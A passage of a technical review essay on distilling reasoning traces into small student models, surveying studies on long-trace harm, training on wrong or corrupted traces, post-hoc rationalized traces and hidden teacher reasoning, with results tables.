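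The gap found on 8 of 11 tasks is also somewhat uncertain. Most results come from a single training run and about 100 test questions per task, so differences of a few points mean little. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no reliable gap, but they had picked tasks that showed no gap, or no reliable benefit from distillation, the first time. The eight tasks that showed a gap have not been repeated.

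They advise checking that distillation helps at all and then, if one teacher is much better at the task, using that one. On the bracket-closing task, for example, the 72B teacher solved 90 training examples and the 14B teacher solved 49. A 1.5B student reached 49% accuracy with the 72B teacher and 14% with the 14B teacher. When training used only the 44 examples that both teachers had solved, the student scored 12% with either. The stronger teacher had helped by supplying more examples, and its explanations were no more useful to this student than the weaker teacher's.

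A student's size alone is also a poor guide to what it can learn. After training on QwQ's traces, 0.5B students' accuracy rose from 27% to 83% on multi-step arithmetic but fell from 48% to 26% on counting objects. Both were among three tasks that had narrowly missed the 30-point threshold.

### Wording first, accuracy later

If small students lose accuracy because they cannot follow the steps, a student that knows more mathematics should lose less. Li and colleagues found this when they compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with a maths-specialised version of the same size, which lost much less accuracy. They conjecture that small students lack the knowledge needed to follow long traces.

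But long traces can also do harm on problems where the student can manage every step. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine students on between 8,000 and 220,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. After 8,000 traces, all nine were worse at maths than before training. Gemma-3-1B fell from 24% to about 6%, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%.

The students learned the style of the traces much faster than any skill. Training on 8,000 traces raised the share of the Qwen students' responses that contained reflection, such as rechecking a step, from under 5% to about 75%. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they took the words a student wrote after training and checked how highly the same student would have ranked them before. The rankings of "wait", "But" and "Let" had changed most.

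Luo and colleagues then tested the students on sums of 5 to 15 operations with whole-number results. These need no outside knowledge and no clever choice of method. After 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on them fell by 30%, and its responses grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. It could do many of these sums before training, so a missing inference cannot explain the loss. Luo and colleagues blame accumulated errors, because a longer trace offers more chances to make a mistake. If each step is right with probability *q*, and the student never corrects an error, the chance that all *n* steps are right is

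$$P(\text{all right}) = q^n.$$

If each step is correct with independent probability *q* = 0.99, the chance that every step is correct is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. Rechecking is supposed to reduce this decline by catching errors, but students trained on 8,000 traces often wrote "wait", restated the equation and made a similar mistake.

More data helped most students. Qwen2.5-14B passed its untrained score after 16,000 traces and Qwen2.5-1.5B after 32,000, and their responses became shorter as they improved. Luo and colleagues suspect that students first copy the surface features of the traces and only later learn the underlying structure. Even after 220,000 traces, the two smallest models they single out still scored below their untrained levels, with Qwen2.5-0.5B at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B at 15%, down from 24%. Li and colleagues used only about 5,000 traces, so their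 students were still in the early stage of training, when nearly all models score worse than they did before training.

Traces may still affect the answers when accuracy is low in this way. If errors accumulate as Luo and colleagues propose, the answers must depend on the traces to some extent, since an early mistake can spoil the answer only if later steps use it. But they inferred that errors accumulate from lengths and scores, and did not change any steps to see whether the answers changed too.

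### What the weights keep

A low accuracy score also doesn't show whether a student reasons badly or never reaches an answer. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) examined the students' weights as well as their scores. They made blended teachers by averaging the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that answers briefly, rather than by mixing long and short traces. The brief model's share of the average is λ, so λ = 0 gives the pure reasoning model and λ = 1 the pure brief one.

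The experiments used three such pairs of models, six values of λ and three students with 0.5B to 1B parameters. Within each pair, every blend taught the same problems, which all the blends had solved. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the student's frozen original ones. The adapter can alter each layer's output along only 16 directions, which makes it possible to compare what different teachers changed.

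The blended teachers did not shift gradually from long reasoning to short answers. Each stopped writing its reflective monologue within a narrow range of λ. The pair below combines a 1.5B student of DeepSeek-R1 with a maths model of the same size:

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per training solution | 1,348 | 679 | 289 |
| Solutions in the monologue format (%) | 100 | 96 | 0 |
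| Hesitation words per 1,000 words | 8.5 | 2.3 | 0.03 |
| Share of the λ = 0 directions kept by the students (%) | 100 | 50–58 | 9–12 |
| Accuracy of the Qwen2.5-0.5B student (%) | 15.2 | 25.8 | 33.8 |

Students whose teachers still wrote monologues shared 5 to 8 of their 16 directions. In this pair, about half of that shared region remained when the solutions became half as long but kept their format, and little remained once they lost the format. Per unit of shortening, about 2.5 times as much of the region was lost in the second step as in the first. This suggests that the region reflects more than length, but the evidence comes from one pair of models and depends on a measure of retention that Kim and colleagues chose after seeing other results.

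They then deleted the region from the students of the pure reasoning models. On average across the nine combinations of student and pair, hesitation words and similar markers fell from 22 to 0.6 per 1,000 words, responses shrank from 4,820 tokens to 1,075, and accuracy rose from 13.9% to 24.7%. The untrained students scored 26.9%, so the deletion recovered most of the accuracy lost in training. In two of the three pairs, it returned students almost exactly to their untrained accuracy, so the region there may just hold most of what they had learned. Deleting random directions from the same adapters sometimes worked nearly as well.

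Adding the region at double strength to students of the brief models made them hesitate early, as in long reasoning, but on average they finished fewer than 5% of their responses. The doubling itself may have disrupted them, since adding the whole long-reasoning update at similar strength also left most responses unfinished.

Much of the accuracy gap that seemed to reflect reasoning ability came from responses that didn't finish. With the pair in the table, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 15.2% at λ = 0 and 34.4% at λ = 1, but 70% of its responses hit the length limit at λ = 0, compared with 4% at λ = 1. Among finished responses, accuracy was 4.4 points higher at λ = 0, and eight of the nine combinations showed the same reversal. This does not show that the long-reasoning students were better reasoners, because the problems they finished were probably easier.

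When asked how many divisors 196 has, one of these students divided 196 by number after number and repeated itself until it hit the limit. With the region deleted, it used the prime factors and answered correctly in 458 tokens. Kim and colleagues chose this example using a rule that required such a contrast, so it may not be typical.

They also cut the long traces to about the length that the edited students wrote and had the students answer from there, which raised average accuracy from 13.9% to 16.0%. This resembles the early-answering test, but they counted correct answers, not answers that stayed the same. Only 37% of the full responses had finished, so most had no original answer to compare with. Testing whether a student's answer depends on its copied reasoning requires a different experiment, which other researchers have run on the students distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

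## Training on reasoning that is wrong, and why answers can still improve

Another way to test whether a student model learns the content of a reasoning trace or only its form is to corrupt the content before training. Students trained on wrong reasoning sometimes answer about as well as students trained on correct reasoning. This may be because their answers don't depend on the reasoning they write. But a wrong trace can also contain many correct steps, and writing extra text before an answer might help regardless of the text's content.

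### Right answers after wrong reasoning

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) used questions that come with a text containing the answer. They used a rule to split each problem into two steps, classifying the question and then quoting the fact that answers it. In one problem, the text lists a man's jobs with their dates, and the question is who else employed him while he worked at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace gives the relation between the jobs as "during" and quotes the line about the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect trace, they substituted a wrong relation and a wrong job but kept the museum as the answer. Such a trace doesn't support the answer that follows it, unlike reasoning written to fit a known answer.

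They fine-tuned two small students on each of three datasets: CoTemp (overlapping dates), MARCO (questions typed into Bing) and bAbI (simple reading exercises).

| Accuracy in % | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
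| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Incorrect traces beat correct ones in three of the six rows. But in five of the six, training on answers alone worked about as well as training on correct traces, or better, so traces were mostly unnecessary for these students. The exception is Qwen3-1.7B on MARCO, where incorrect traces produced about three-quarters of the gain from correct ones.

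The correct traces may have hurt performance on CoTemp because they leave out the intermediate steps. The student has to write a relation such as "during" before it has compared any dates, and it chose the right one less than half the time.

Right answers often followed wrong traces. After training on correct traces, 71.5% of bAbI test problems had a right answer and a wrong trace, and 22.6% had both right. According to the abstract, correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. Judging by the other scores, 28% is roughly the share of all CoTemp problems on which Qwen3-1.7B got both the trace and the answer right, not the share of its correct traces that led to right answers. That second share seems to have been about 57%, only a little above the student's overall accuracy of 53%.

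Bhambri and colleagues found no statistically significant link between correct traces and correct answers in students trained on incorrect traces, and they concluded that the two are independent. The test cannot establish independence, because it may have missed a weak link. The students' own traces also contained useful content. On CoTemp, they included the right fact 57% and 74% of the time, although the training traces had always included a wrong one.

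In the same study, 100 people rated how easy different traces were to follow. Each of four groups of 25 saw five CoTemp examples with one kind of trace: DeepSeek-R1's own, a summary of it, an explanation of it, or the correct two-step trace. Participants rated how much the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion on a five-point scale, giving the two-step traces 4.86 and R1's 3.31. They rated the mental demand of reading R1's traces at 4.65 and the two-step traces at 2.31. Yet R1's traces produced the most accurate students for three of the four models tested, and the two-step traces produced the least accurate.

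The two-step traces are far shorter, so the participants may largely have been rating length. They also gave those traces high marks for "faithfulness", but the questions in that category covered gaps in the reasoning and consistency with the text, not whether the answer depended on the trace.

### Traces that end in wrong answers

Bhambri and colleagues always included the right answer in their students' training data. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) also trained students on solutions with wrong answers. They sampled 64 solutions to each problem from a teacher model, Gemma-2-27B-IT in most experiments, sorted them by final answer, and trained separate students on the right-answer and wrong-answer traces. They trained another group of students on the human-written solutions in the datasets.

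The tasks were MATH, GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MBPP (short Python programs) and Countdown, in which the model must combine a few given numbers to reach a target and for which there are no human-written solutions. The table shows some of the results, alongside the same models' scores before fine-tuning, when the prompt contained four worked examples.

| Accuracy in % | Before fine-tuning | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
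|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | – | 21 | 38 |

Training on wrong-answer traces beat training on human solutions in every comparison here, and on MBPP for all three students tested. But human solutions were a weak baseline, since in two of the three rows that include them, training on them did no better than putting four examples in the prompt. On MATH, wrong-answer traces beat the four-example prompt by only two points, although their gain over human solutions held up in five repeated runs. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already solved 53% of MATH, gained nothing from wrong-answer traces.

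The GSM8K gains are much larger, but the comparison between right-answer and wrong-answer traces is less controlled there. The teacher produced wrong answers for only 594 problems, which were probably harder than average, while the right-answer traces came from a random selection. On Countdown, right-answer traces were clearly better.

### Closeness to the student's own writing

Chandra and colleagues' main explanation is that the teacher's traces resemble what the student would write, so the student can learn from them more easily. Before training, Gemma-2-2B had an average loss of 0.86 on the human solutions to MATH, compared with 0.57 on the teacher's traces with right answers and 0.58 on those with wrong answers. On this view, how close a trace is to the student's own distribution can matter more than whether it is correct.

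They tested this by having the teacher reword the human solutions while keeping the same logical steps. Accuracy on MATH rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, above the 34% that Gemma-2-9B reached with right-answer traces. On MBPP, rewording the human programs raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 28% to 46%. The original solutions were already correct, so these gains cannot have come from fixing errors in them.

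The rewording may have changed more than closeness, however. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, fell only from 3.996 to 3.873, a small change to explain gains of this size. In the paper's printed example, the reworded solution ends with the "Final Answer" line that the test prompt specifies, and the human original does not. Some students may therefore have gained partly by learning to end their answers with that line.

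Other experiments suggest that closeness helps only up to a point. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 with traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Students trained on the DeepSeek traces reached a much lower training loss but did worse on reasoning tests. Removing frequently branching traces improved the results.

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that a student model learns most from reasoning traces that it would be unlikely to write itself, but whose individual tokens rank fairly high among its predictions. Traces that it would have written anyway teach it little.

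### How much the steps matter

Closeness cannot explain the results of another test in *Shape of Thought*. Chandra and colleagues asked the same teacher to answer MATH problems with solutions that were flawed at every step. In one problem, 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade, and the question is how many lemons make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, later divides by a cube root, and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3.

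These traces were as close to the student as correct ones, with a starting loss of 0.59. But as they replaced 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the right-answer traces, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces had given 19%. Both sets came from the same teacher and always ended in wrong answers, so the 11-point difference between them most likely comes from the reasoning steps.

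Much of the reasoning in the ordinary wrong-answer traces was correct. In one problem, a woman divides 24 kilos of sugar equally among four bags and loses half of one bag. The trace correctly gives 6 kilos per bag and 3 kilos lost, but then counts 3 kilos instead of 6 for each of the three full bags. Chandra and colleagues checked ten of Gemma's wrong-answer traces by hand and found only minor problems in six. Four of ten right-answer traces contained wrong reasoning.

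Ten traces is a small sample, but a larger check gave a similar result. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), two language models graded 10,000 wrong attempts from each dataset and judged most of the intermediate reasoning correct. Models may even learn something from such traces that they don't learn from successful ones. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B improved more broadly outside mathematics after training only on wrong-answer traces than after training only on right-answer ones.

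Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, concluded that the structure of a reasoning trace matters far more than the content of its individual steps. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long traces, which raised its average on four maths tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. Training on traces with wrong answers still gave 63.1%, and training on correct traces with 70% of their digits replaced at random gave 62.0%. Putting the steps in random order removed the gain, leaving the average at 56.1%.

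Another possible explanation for the digit result is that the student was still learning from the content and tolerated the noise in it. If 70% of digits are replaced by one drawn at random from all ten, the right digit still appears 30% + 7% = 37% of the time, and each wrong one only 7%. The right digit is therefore still the best guess for a student that can work it out. When all the digits are random, the right one is no more common than the others, and accuracy in the experiment fell to 2.7%. Putting the steps in random order also damages content, because a step no longer follows from the one before it.

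### Grade-school problems with checkable steps

Most of these studies could check only the final answer automatically. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, which generates artificial grade-school math problems and records which quantities each calculation needs. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine), a salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The task is to find the number of organs in the marsh.

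All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 is kept. In the correct trace, there are 21 manatees, then 21 + 18 = 16 organs per manatee, and finally 21 × 16 = 14. A program checks that each step uses only quantities defined earlier, takes exactly the inputs the problem requires, and gets the arithmetic right. It also checks that the trace ends with the quantity asked for. It does not check how a step combines its inputs, so a few traces pass with a wrong answer.

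A model with 124 million parameters was trained from scratch on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On new problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its right answers had invalid traces. That share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, where the model answered 58% of problems correctly. At 23 operations, a reader could find no error in about half of these invalid traces without comparing them with the problem.

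However, many of the errors were narrow. Of the 750 right answers with invalid traces at 23 operations, 352 had traces that the program could not parse, in one case because the model wrote a capital U after defining a lowercase u. Another 377 had a step with the wrong inputs. In 234 of those, the wrong input or the step's result happened to have the right value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. In 20, the error reached the answer but made no difference to it, and in four the trace never used the wrong value again.

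### An invalid trace is not necessarily unused

An answer can depend on a trace that contains a wrong step. If a model labels the right number with the wrong quantity's name and then calculates with that number, the trace is invalid, but the answer may depend on it completely. Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces to see what the traces' content contributed.

| Accuracy in %, by number of operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
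|---|---|---|---|
| Valid traces | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Answers only | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Traces from other problems | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |

Models trained on other problems' traces still answered 82% of problems within the training range, whereas always answering zero would score about 15%. The average is high because most of those problems are short. Models trained on answers alone did better, at 88%, so the extra tokens in the irrelevant traces gave no advantage. The models appear not to have used those traces to reach their answers.

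The scrambled traces were never valid either, but they helped a lot. In one printed example, the model writes a jumble of words and numbers, then continues in ordinary sentences, using two correct intermediate results from the jumble, 13 and 22. In another, it uses a 5 from the jumble where the correct value is 19, and gets the answer wrong. These examples suggest that the model stores useful results in text that a reader cannot follow.

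Irrelevant traces can help in other tasks. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using the log of a standard search algorithm as the trace. On new mazes of the same type, the models found a correct path 79.9% of the time after training on correct logs, 83.3% after training on logs from other mazes, and 10.0% after training on paths alone. The models trained on irrelevant logs never wrote a valid log, and later reinforcement learning raised their accuracy further.

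Extra tokens let a transformer do more calculations in parallel, but it may need to write down intermediate results in a long chain where each step depends on the last. Puduppully and colleagues suggest this kind of difference between iGSM problems and mazes. Harder iGSM problems need longer chains of calculation, whereas the unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on a grid of the same size.

In a smaller maze experiment, replacing a few correct logs with irrelevant ones lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered when nearly all the logs were irrelevant. A model trained mostly on correct logs may learn to rely on them and then make mistakes when one is irrelevant. If none of the logs are relevant, it can learn to ignore them. Valmeekam and colleagues attribute the pattern to consistency.

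All these comparisons change what the student learns from. Edits to the student's own trace after training, like those of Lanham and colleagues, could separate the three explanations, which predict different results:

| Edit to the student's trace | Student ignores the trace | Extra tokens help | Correct steps help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | Little change | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
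| Replace it with unrelated text of equal length | Little change | Little change | Accuracy falls |
| Change a number that a later step needs | Little change | Little change | Answer often changes to match |

Bhambri and colleagues, Chandra and colleagues, and Puduppully and colleagues did not make these edits. Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure whether the trace records the computation behind the answer. The explanations are also compatible, since a student may need a trace on hard problems and ignore it on easy ones.

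*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that similar edits, which inserted hints into the traces of three other large reasoning models, reliably changed the models' answers.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports a more specific test, in which Qwen3 models answered HotpotQA questions with the source text still in view. When the experimenters replaced the correct answer in a model's trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, 51% to 58% of previously correct answers became wrong. When they deleted a step instead, only 5% to 11% did. Rewording the trace also caused far fewer errors than replacing the answer, so unfamiliar text alone does not explain the result. For these models, the answer stated in the trace affected the final answer much more than a typical reasoning step did.

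## Training on reasoning written after the answer was known

A student model can be unable to follow a trace that is correct at every step if the writer already knew the answer. A writer who knows that 8,051 = 83 × 97 might begin with "Try dividing by 83", and the division leaves no remainder. The student has no reason to pick 83 over any other prime, so copying many such lines teaches it the confident guessing that Gao described. Something similar can happen when a model does most of its thinking out of sight and shows only a short text, because the student must reproduce conclusions without the work behind them.

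Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an early form of this practice in *STaR*. They had GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, write reasoning for a set of questions, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. The loop stalled on questions the model never got right, because those supplied no training examples. In a step they called rationalization, they put the correct answer to each of these questions in the prompt and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on that reasoning with the answer removed from the prompt, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

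One example in the prompt asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and marks "grocery cart" as correct. The accompanying reasoning is a restatement of the question followed by the claim that a grocery cart makes the most sense. Even so, the method worked well for its time. GPT-J reached 72.5% on a test of common sense, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. Rationalization also helped the model learn to add long numbers faster. In addition, the digits determine every line of the working, so a writer who already knows the total has little room to make up steps.

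### Measuring the answer's influence on a trace

Many questions have good answers, but few of those answers come with the reasoning behind them, so developers have models write it afterwards. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this reverse chain-of-thought generation in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They used questions people had asked chatbots, so the "answer" *a* is a whole reply rather than a number. They scored the answer's influence on a reasoning trace in three ways.

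The lexical score is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the trace. It ignores words already in the question and gives rare words more weight. The trajectory score measures how much a view of the answer would narrow down the next token while the trace is being written:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(\cdot \mid x, r_{\le t}) - H(\cdot \mid x, a, r_{\le t})\Big].$$

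Here *T* is the length of the trace and *H* is entropy, which is higher the more widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the model gives two tokens a 50% probability each without the answer, and gives one token 100% with the answer, that position contributes one bit. To save computation, Peng and colleagues calculated the difference at only five points in each trace.

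The probabilistic score measures how much the trace helps a model predict the answer:

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(a \mid x, r) - \ell(a \mid x)}{-\ell(a \mid x)},$$

where *ℓ* is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and scores outside the range from 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1. An answer that costs 2 bits per token given the question alone, and 1.5 bits given the trace as well, scores 0.25. This score is hard to interpret, because a trace that really derives its answer also makes the answer easier to predict. Peng and colleagues accept this and treat only a disproportionately high score as a warning sign.

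The trajectory score separates the cases more clearly. Multiplied by 100, the score was 2.3 for traces that Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote without seeing the answer and 31.5 for traces it wrote with the answer in view.

Telling the writer not to reveal the answer until the end does not appear to help. This instruction slightly lowered the lexical score, but the trajectory score rose to 34.7. Peng and colleagues compare the model to a person who is told not to think of a white bear and so keeps thinking of one, but the evidence that the instruction backfires is thin. When they repeated the test with Qwen3-8B, the rise was only about one point on a rescaled score from 0 to 100. An earlier measure had also seemed to show the effect, but it mostly disappeared in a cleaner rerun. Kim and colleagues instead asked a writer that could see the solution to express as much uncertainty as possible. This made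 its traces longer but only partly restored the doubt that seeing the solution had suppressed.

In Peng and colleagues' own remedy, the writer first produces a skeleton, which is a list of abstract steps. Each step has a label, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a description, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The writer then expands the skeleton into a full trace. Although the writer could see the answer throughout, the trajectory score fell to 22.8, which removed only about 30% of the difference between traces written with and without the answer. In a second version, they first fine-tuned the writer to produce such skeletons reliably.

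They then trained students on reverse traces for 100,000 questions. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on two tests of chat ability (ArenaHard and MultiChallenge), science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and competition maths (AIME 2025).

| How the writer produced the traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on traces | – | – | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Plain request | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
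| Told to hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| Told so more forcefully | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Students trained on the skeleton traces scored higher on all four tests. But with the larger Qwen3-32B, the basic skeleton method only tied with the plain request on AIME, at 56.7%. The link to the influence scores is also indirect, because those scores are for traces from a 4-billion-parameter model, while the students were trained on traces from a 235-billion-parameter model.

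Training on chat questions might have caused much of the fall on AIME from 70.0% to 33.3%, however the traces were written. The training questions contained little competition maths, and Peng and colleagues report no AIME score for a student trained on the same questions with traces written without the answers, so the fall is not strong evidence against reverse traces. On a smaller set of 16,000 questions, they compared reverse traces with a strong model's ordinary reasoning and replies, and the ArenaHard scores were close, at 44.0 and 45.2.

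### The same problems with and without the answer

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared training on mathematical reasoning written with and without the answer in view. Qwen3-8B wrote traces for 935 problems, once seeing only the problem and once also seeing the correct answer, with a request for reasoning that arrives at it. Lee and colleagues kept only traces that ended in the right answer, then trained one copy of the same model on each set.

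| Accuracy in % | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on traces written without the answer | 95.4 | 95.1 | 71.7 |
| Trained on traces written towards the answer | 90.5 | 78.9 | 44.4 |

The model scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before training, so training on its own ordinary traces had made no difference. Training on traces written to reach a known answer lowered its score by about 20 points on the two hardest levels of MATH-500 and did not lower it on the easiest problems. These traces were also shorter, but length does not explain the loss, because the model still scored 95.0% when trained on ordinary traces cut to the same length.

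The model had also solved all 935 problems without help, so none of the conclusions were beyond it. The damage seems to have come from how the traces were written. When the model could see the answer, 47% of its traces stated it within the first fifth of the text, compared with 27% when it could not. The student learned to do the same. On MATH-500, where neither student could see the correct answer, 49% of its traces gave its final answer that early, compared with 37% for the other student. Some of these early mentions are probably coincidences, since a short number can easily turn up in a calculation.

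Lee and colleagues also split the damaging traces by where the answer first appeared. Training on the 438 that stated it early gave 64.2% on MATH-500, compared with 94.0% for ordinary traces on the same problems. Training on the other 497 gave 86.2%, compared with 94.8%. Across three training seeds, they reported that the early group lost 16.9 points more than the other group, which is less than the 21.2 points these scores imply.

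Part of the drop in accuracy came from responses that never finished. The student trained on traces written with the answer already known gave no usable answer on 7.4% of problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. It wrote traces about 29% longer than the other student's, even though it had been trained on shorter ones. On problems both students answered, it was still 9.5 points less accurate.

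Seeing the answer did little harm by itself. When the prompt showed the answer but told the writer to derive the result first, the student scored 90.7%. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. Probability theory helps to explain why the instruction matters so much. If a model writes a trace and then an answer in the ordinary way, and a developer keeps only the attempts that reach the correct answer *a*, the kept traces follow

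$$P(r \mid x, a) = \frac{P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)}{P(a \mid x)}.$$

Keeping only the traces that reach the correct answer therefore already conditions them on that answer, which did no harm in this experiment. When the answer is in the prompt, the model samples traces from a different distribution, which depends on the prompt's instructions for using the answer.

Filtering takes a lot of compute on hard problems, however. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts for every trace the developer keeps, so Zelikman and colleagues used hints, but only on problems the model had failed. Because Lee and colleagues used hints on every problem, their experiment doesn't measure how much harm a few rationalized traces would do among many ordinary ones.

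Lee and colleagues also found a loss on coding tasks, but none on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. They did not test whether the student's answers depend on its traces. A student that names its answer early and then argues for it may be writing post-hoc reasoning, or it may be treating that answer as a guess it could still revise. Researchers could distinguish the two only by editing the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

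### Thinking that stays out of sight

A teacher model can leave most of its work out of the trace even when it has never seen the answer. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to operate websites by copying Gemini 3 Pro. The teacher wrote about 1,000 characters of reasoning before each action, such as a click. The student learned from 2,322 runs that a language-model judge had marked as successful. Lù and Reddy then changed the reasoning in the training data and tested each student on 381 tasks from WebArena, which has working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum.

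| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Full traces | 41.5 |
| None, actions only | 33.6 |
| Each trace cut to 500 characters | 31.0 |
| Each trace cut to 250 characters | 26.8 |
| Full traces from a teacher with a larger thinking budget | 24.4 |
| Student before training | 31.0 |

Cutting a trace short removes its end, where the teacher is most likely to choose an action, so the student has to predict an action that follows from thoughts missing from the text. Lù and Reddy suggest that a student learns less from a truncated thought than from none. The student trained on traces cut to 500 characters differed from the one trained on actions alone by only about 10 tasks out of 381, which could easily be chance. The student trained on 250 characters completed about 26 fewer tasks than the one trained on actions alone, which is firmer evidence.

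The last teacher was allowed more thinking before each action, but its visible traces did not get longer. Lù and Reddy guess that it did more of its reasoning internally and wrote down something closer to a summary. The student could learn only from the summary, and it performed worse than before training.

They offer another explanation, that the teacher itself performs worse when it thinks for longer. It completed 64% to 79% of the training tasks with the larger budget, depending on the site, and 69% to 85% with the smaller one. That difference seems too small to account for a 17-point drop in the student. The two settings yielded similar numbers of training examples from successful runs (15,351 and 16,353), and a student trained on all of the smaller-budget teacher's runs, including failures, still completed 37.0% of the tasks. Hidden thinking is therefore a plausible cause, but Lù and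 Reddy did not compare what the teacher wrote with what it had left out. They measured only task success, so we don't know whether the best student's actions depend on the reasoning it writes first.

### Rewriting traces to suit the student

If a trace fails because its writer knew or did too much, a developer can start from the student's attempt and change only what needs changing. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this for questions that come with paragraphs of evidence, some of them irrelevant. Answering usually takes two or more facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born.

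The student writes four drafts, and the method selects one. If the draft's answer is right, a larger model revises the reasoning against the evidence without receiving the correct answer separately. If the draft's answer is wrong, the larger model also sees the correct answer and repairs the reasoning. An untrained copy of the student then reads the draft and the rewrites, along with the question and the evidence. The method considers only the traces that lead this copy to the right answer, and keeps the one that makes that answer most probable. If no trace leads the copy to the right answer, training uses the student's draft if its answer was right, and otherwise the correct answer alone.

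In the main experiment, the larger model's revisions changed about 1% of the tokens in drafts with right answers and 30% in drafts with wrong ones. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right answer after different kinds of training on questions from MuSiQue. The other two datasets test whether the training carried over.

| Exact answers in % | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
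| Before training | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| The same, plus STaR's rationalization | 51.0 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
| Rewritten without the student's draft | 55.4 | 48.3 | 57.0 |
| Rewritten from the student's draft | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

On MuSiQue itself, training on rewritten traces beat training on answers alone by only two points. The benefit appears mainly on the other datasets, where training on answers alone lowered accuracy. Some of the gain over the untrained model may come from formatting, because a Qwen response without a properly marked answer scored zero.

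The last two rows are the most informative because the larger model had the same access to the correct answers in both. When it wrote traces without the student's draft, the student trained on them scored 20 points lower on 2Wiki. Leaving the wrong drafts unrepaired lowered the 2Wiki score by only 6 points.

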